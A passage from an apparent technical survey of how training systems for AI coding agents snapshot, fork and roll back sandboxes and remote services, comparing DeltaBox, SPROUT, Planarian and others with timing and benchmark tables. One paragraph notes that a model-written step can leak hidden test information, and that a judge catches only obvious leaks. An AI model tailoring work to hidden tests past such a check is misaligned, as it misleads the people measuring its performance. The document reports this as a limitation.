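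A rollback has to account for running programs because their memory can refer to files on the disk. Suppose an agent starts a web server, which loads the project's settings, then edits them and restarts the server. If a rollback restores only the files, the server still uses the later settings, and if it restores only the server's memory, the server may write its old data over newer files. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the files and running programs as a single state that the system must save and restore together.

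Network connections need separate treatment because two forks can't both keep using the same connection to a remote computer. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical programs, saves running processes but closes their connections during a restore, and each fork then opens its own. The system checks that the restored programs respond, but the paper notes that this doesn't prove the two states are equivalent.

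Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding background processes. Every command must finish before the step ends, so any state that persists between steps is on disk. Their system, SPROUT, records the disk blocks that changed after each step and can start a new virtual machine from the state after any step. Saving only the disk takes less storage than saving both disk and memory, but forbidding background processes rules out tasks where a server has to keep running between steps.

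A continuation also needs the agent's context. Graviet and Shah gave restored sandboxes to agents with no memory of the earlier work, and these agents often used their tokens to rediscover that work. On five command-line tasks, branching from snapshots succeeded in 6 of 25 trials, while starting over with the same total number of tokens succeeded in 17. The agents in restored sandboxes also had less of the token budget left, and some had to continue from a wrong approach.

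SPROUT saves each disk state with its matching context. It branches only between steps, because a sandbox halfway through a step's commands has no matching context. Liu and colleagues used SPROUT to train Qwen3.8-27B, with two complete episodes per task and three continuations from each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
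| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |

An update took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77, but only part of the gain came from reusing saved states. If both complete episodes failed, the model used the test feedback to choose where to resume, then wrote the first new step itself, following a hint derived from that feedback. In a separate search experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing this written step lowered the share of tasks solved from 85.8 to 49.6 percent, not far above the 42.5 percent for a single attempt.

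The written step can also leak information about the hidden tests. Liu and colleagues tell the model not to mention the tests and have a judge reject steps that do. This prevents obvious leaks, but a step can still address a tested case specifically without mentioning the test.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores a sandbox

DeltaBox saves only what changes at each step, because saving everything every time would be wasteful. In the searches that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed only about 0.005 percent of the file data and 12.2 percent of the process memory.

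DeltaBox stores files in read-only layers with a writable one on top, as DSec does. To take a snapshot, it makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it. If the agent later edits an old file, the file system copies only the affected 4-kilobyte blocks into the new layer. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the earlier stack of layers. Standard Linux layering fixes the stack when the file system starts, so Dong and colleagues modified it to allow switching while programs have files open.

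To save the state of memory, DeltaBox duplicates the agent's process between actions and freezes the duplicate. The two processes initially share memory, and the operating system copies a page only when one of them changes it. To return to this point, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers and makes a new process from the frozen one.

A snapshot takes an average of 10.83 milliseconds and happens entirely while the model is generating its next action, so the agent doesn't wait. A rollback takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds. DeltaBox also writes the process to disk in the background. If it has discarded the frozen duplicate to free memory, it can restore the process from disk in 9.29 milliseconds.

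Dong and colleagues ran the same recorded searches on several other systems:

| Method | Save (milliseconds) | Restore (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, rerun the commands | 313, once per search | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual machine, changes only | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copy the files, save the processes separately | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 840 | 644 |
| E2B virtual machine | 1,072 | 425 |
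| DeltaBox | 10.83, hidden | 1.86 |

The virtual-machine systems are slower mainly because they pause and restart a whole machine. After an E2B restore, for instance, 61 percent of the time goes to waiting for the agent process to respond. DeltaBox instead restores processes inside a running machine. In complete searches, managing state took 1–2 percent of the time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51 percent with E2B and CubeSandbox.

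The benefit would be smaller in ordinary training. These searches restored a state about 28 times in 30 iterations, and the model and tools took only about two seconds per iteration. An E2B snapshot after each of the 47 steps in an average episode from Cui and colleagues would add about 50 seconds, or 13 percent. Saving only four chosen steps would add about 4 seconds. Fast snapshots are most useful when the system has to save every step because it doesn't yet know where it will branch.

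DeltaBox can also create up to 64 forks from one state in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. The forks share one virtual machine and its kernel, so they are less isolated than separate machines would be. DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the repository directory it manages, so a package that one fork installs elsewhere could affect the others. The training system would have to put such directories under DeltaBox's control or make them read-only.

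When snapshots were kept without limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. One remedy is to skip the full snapshot for steps that only read files, which accounted for 77 percent of snapshots in one test. To return to such a step, DeltaBox restores the previous full snapshot and repeats the reads.

### Undoing changes in remote services

Restoring a sandbox snapshot doesn't undo changes to outside services. If an agent deletes a record from a remote database, the record is still missing after the rollback.

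*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends the agent's remote requests through a proxy so that their effects can be undone. Before a database command runs, the proxy saves the rows that the command will change. Afterwards, it records the keys of any rows the command added or changed. A rollback uses this information to undo the commands in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. The proxy rejects any request that it doesn't know how to undo.

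Planarian freezes the sandbox's processes while it takes snapshots between tool calls, so that the local and remote states match. This works only if nobody else is changing the same remote data. On 50 database tasks, managing both kinds of state added about 3 percent to the completion time. On nine system administration tasks, taking a snapshot of only the sandbox after every tool call added 1 percent, while the full snapshots built into Podman, a container program, added 20 percent.

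Undoing changes is enough for rollback but not for parallel forks. If two forks share one database, each will see the other's changes. Planarian therefore blocks a fork from using the service unless the database can create separate branches of its own.

Planarian is also designed to help an agent recover from mistakes, so it keeps the agent's memory of the failed attempt. To estimate a step's value, a training system would have to remove that memory. Otherwise, the continuation would start with information that the agent didn't have at that step.

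Some tool calls, such as those that make a payment, can't be undone reliably. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging these calls. If a restored agent makes an equivalent call, it receives the recorded response instead of running the call again. For most training tasks, it is simpler to run a copy of the service inside the sandbox, where an ordinary snapshot can include it.

### What each kind of step reward needs

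The methods differ in how much work they add for the sandboxes and for the model:

| Basis of the step reward | Extra sandbox work | Extra model work |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or failed commands | None | None |
| Relevant files opened | None, but needs a list of those files | None |
| Matching states across episodes | None with action labels as in RTMC; a probe per edit if test results define the state | None |
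| Tests after each edit | A second sandbox or a copy of the state, and a test run per edit | None |
| Continuations from chosen steps | Snapshots with matching context; a sandbox and final tests for each continuation | The rest of the episode for each continuation |
| A judge that reads | None | Up to one judgment per step |
| A judge that runs code | Access to the agent's current files, or a copy | Several model calls per judgment |

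Probes mainly use CPUs, while continuations and judges mainly use GPUs. In Cui and colleagues' bug-repair run, all the probes for an average episode took about 36 seconds of sandbox time. A single continuation from the middle of an episode would need about 163 seconds of text generation, plus a sandbox and a final test run. Probes therefore require much less additional compute for a team with idle CPUs, but they can't score searches and reads.

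Judges that only read episodes need no extra sandboxes during training, but developers can use forks to check their judgments. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed episodes, then ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each marked step. At 64 of the 95 distinct marked steps, the estimated chance of success didn't fall. Some of these steps may still be mistakes, because so few continuations could easily miss a small drop, and a mistake may do little harm if the agent usually recovers from it. But the estimate fell by 20 points or more at only four of the marked steps, so penalizing every marked step would mostly have missed the decisions that caused the failures. The full set of measurements took an average of 331 continuations per episode, which is feasible for testing a judge on a few dozen episodes but not for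 scoring every episode in training.
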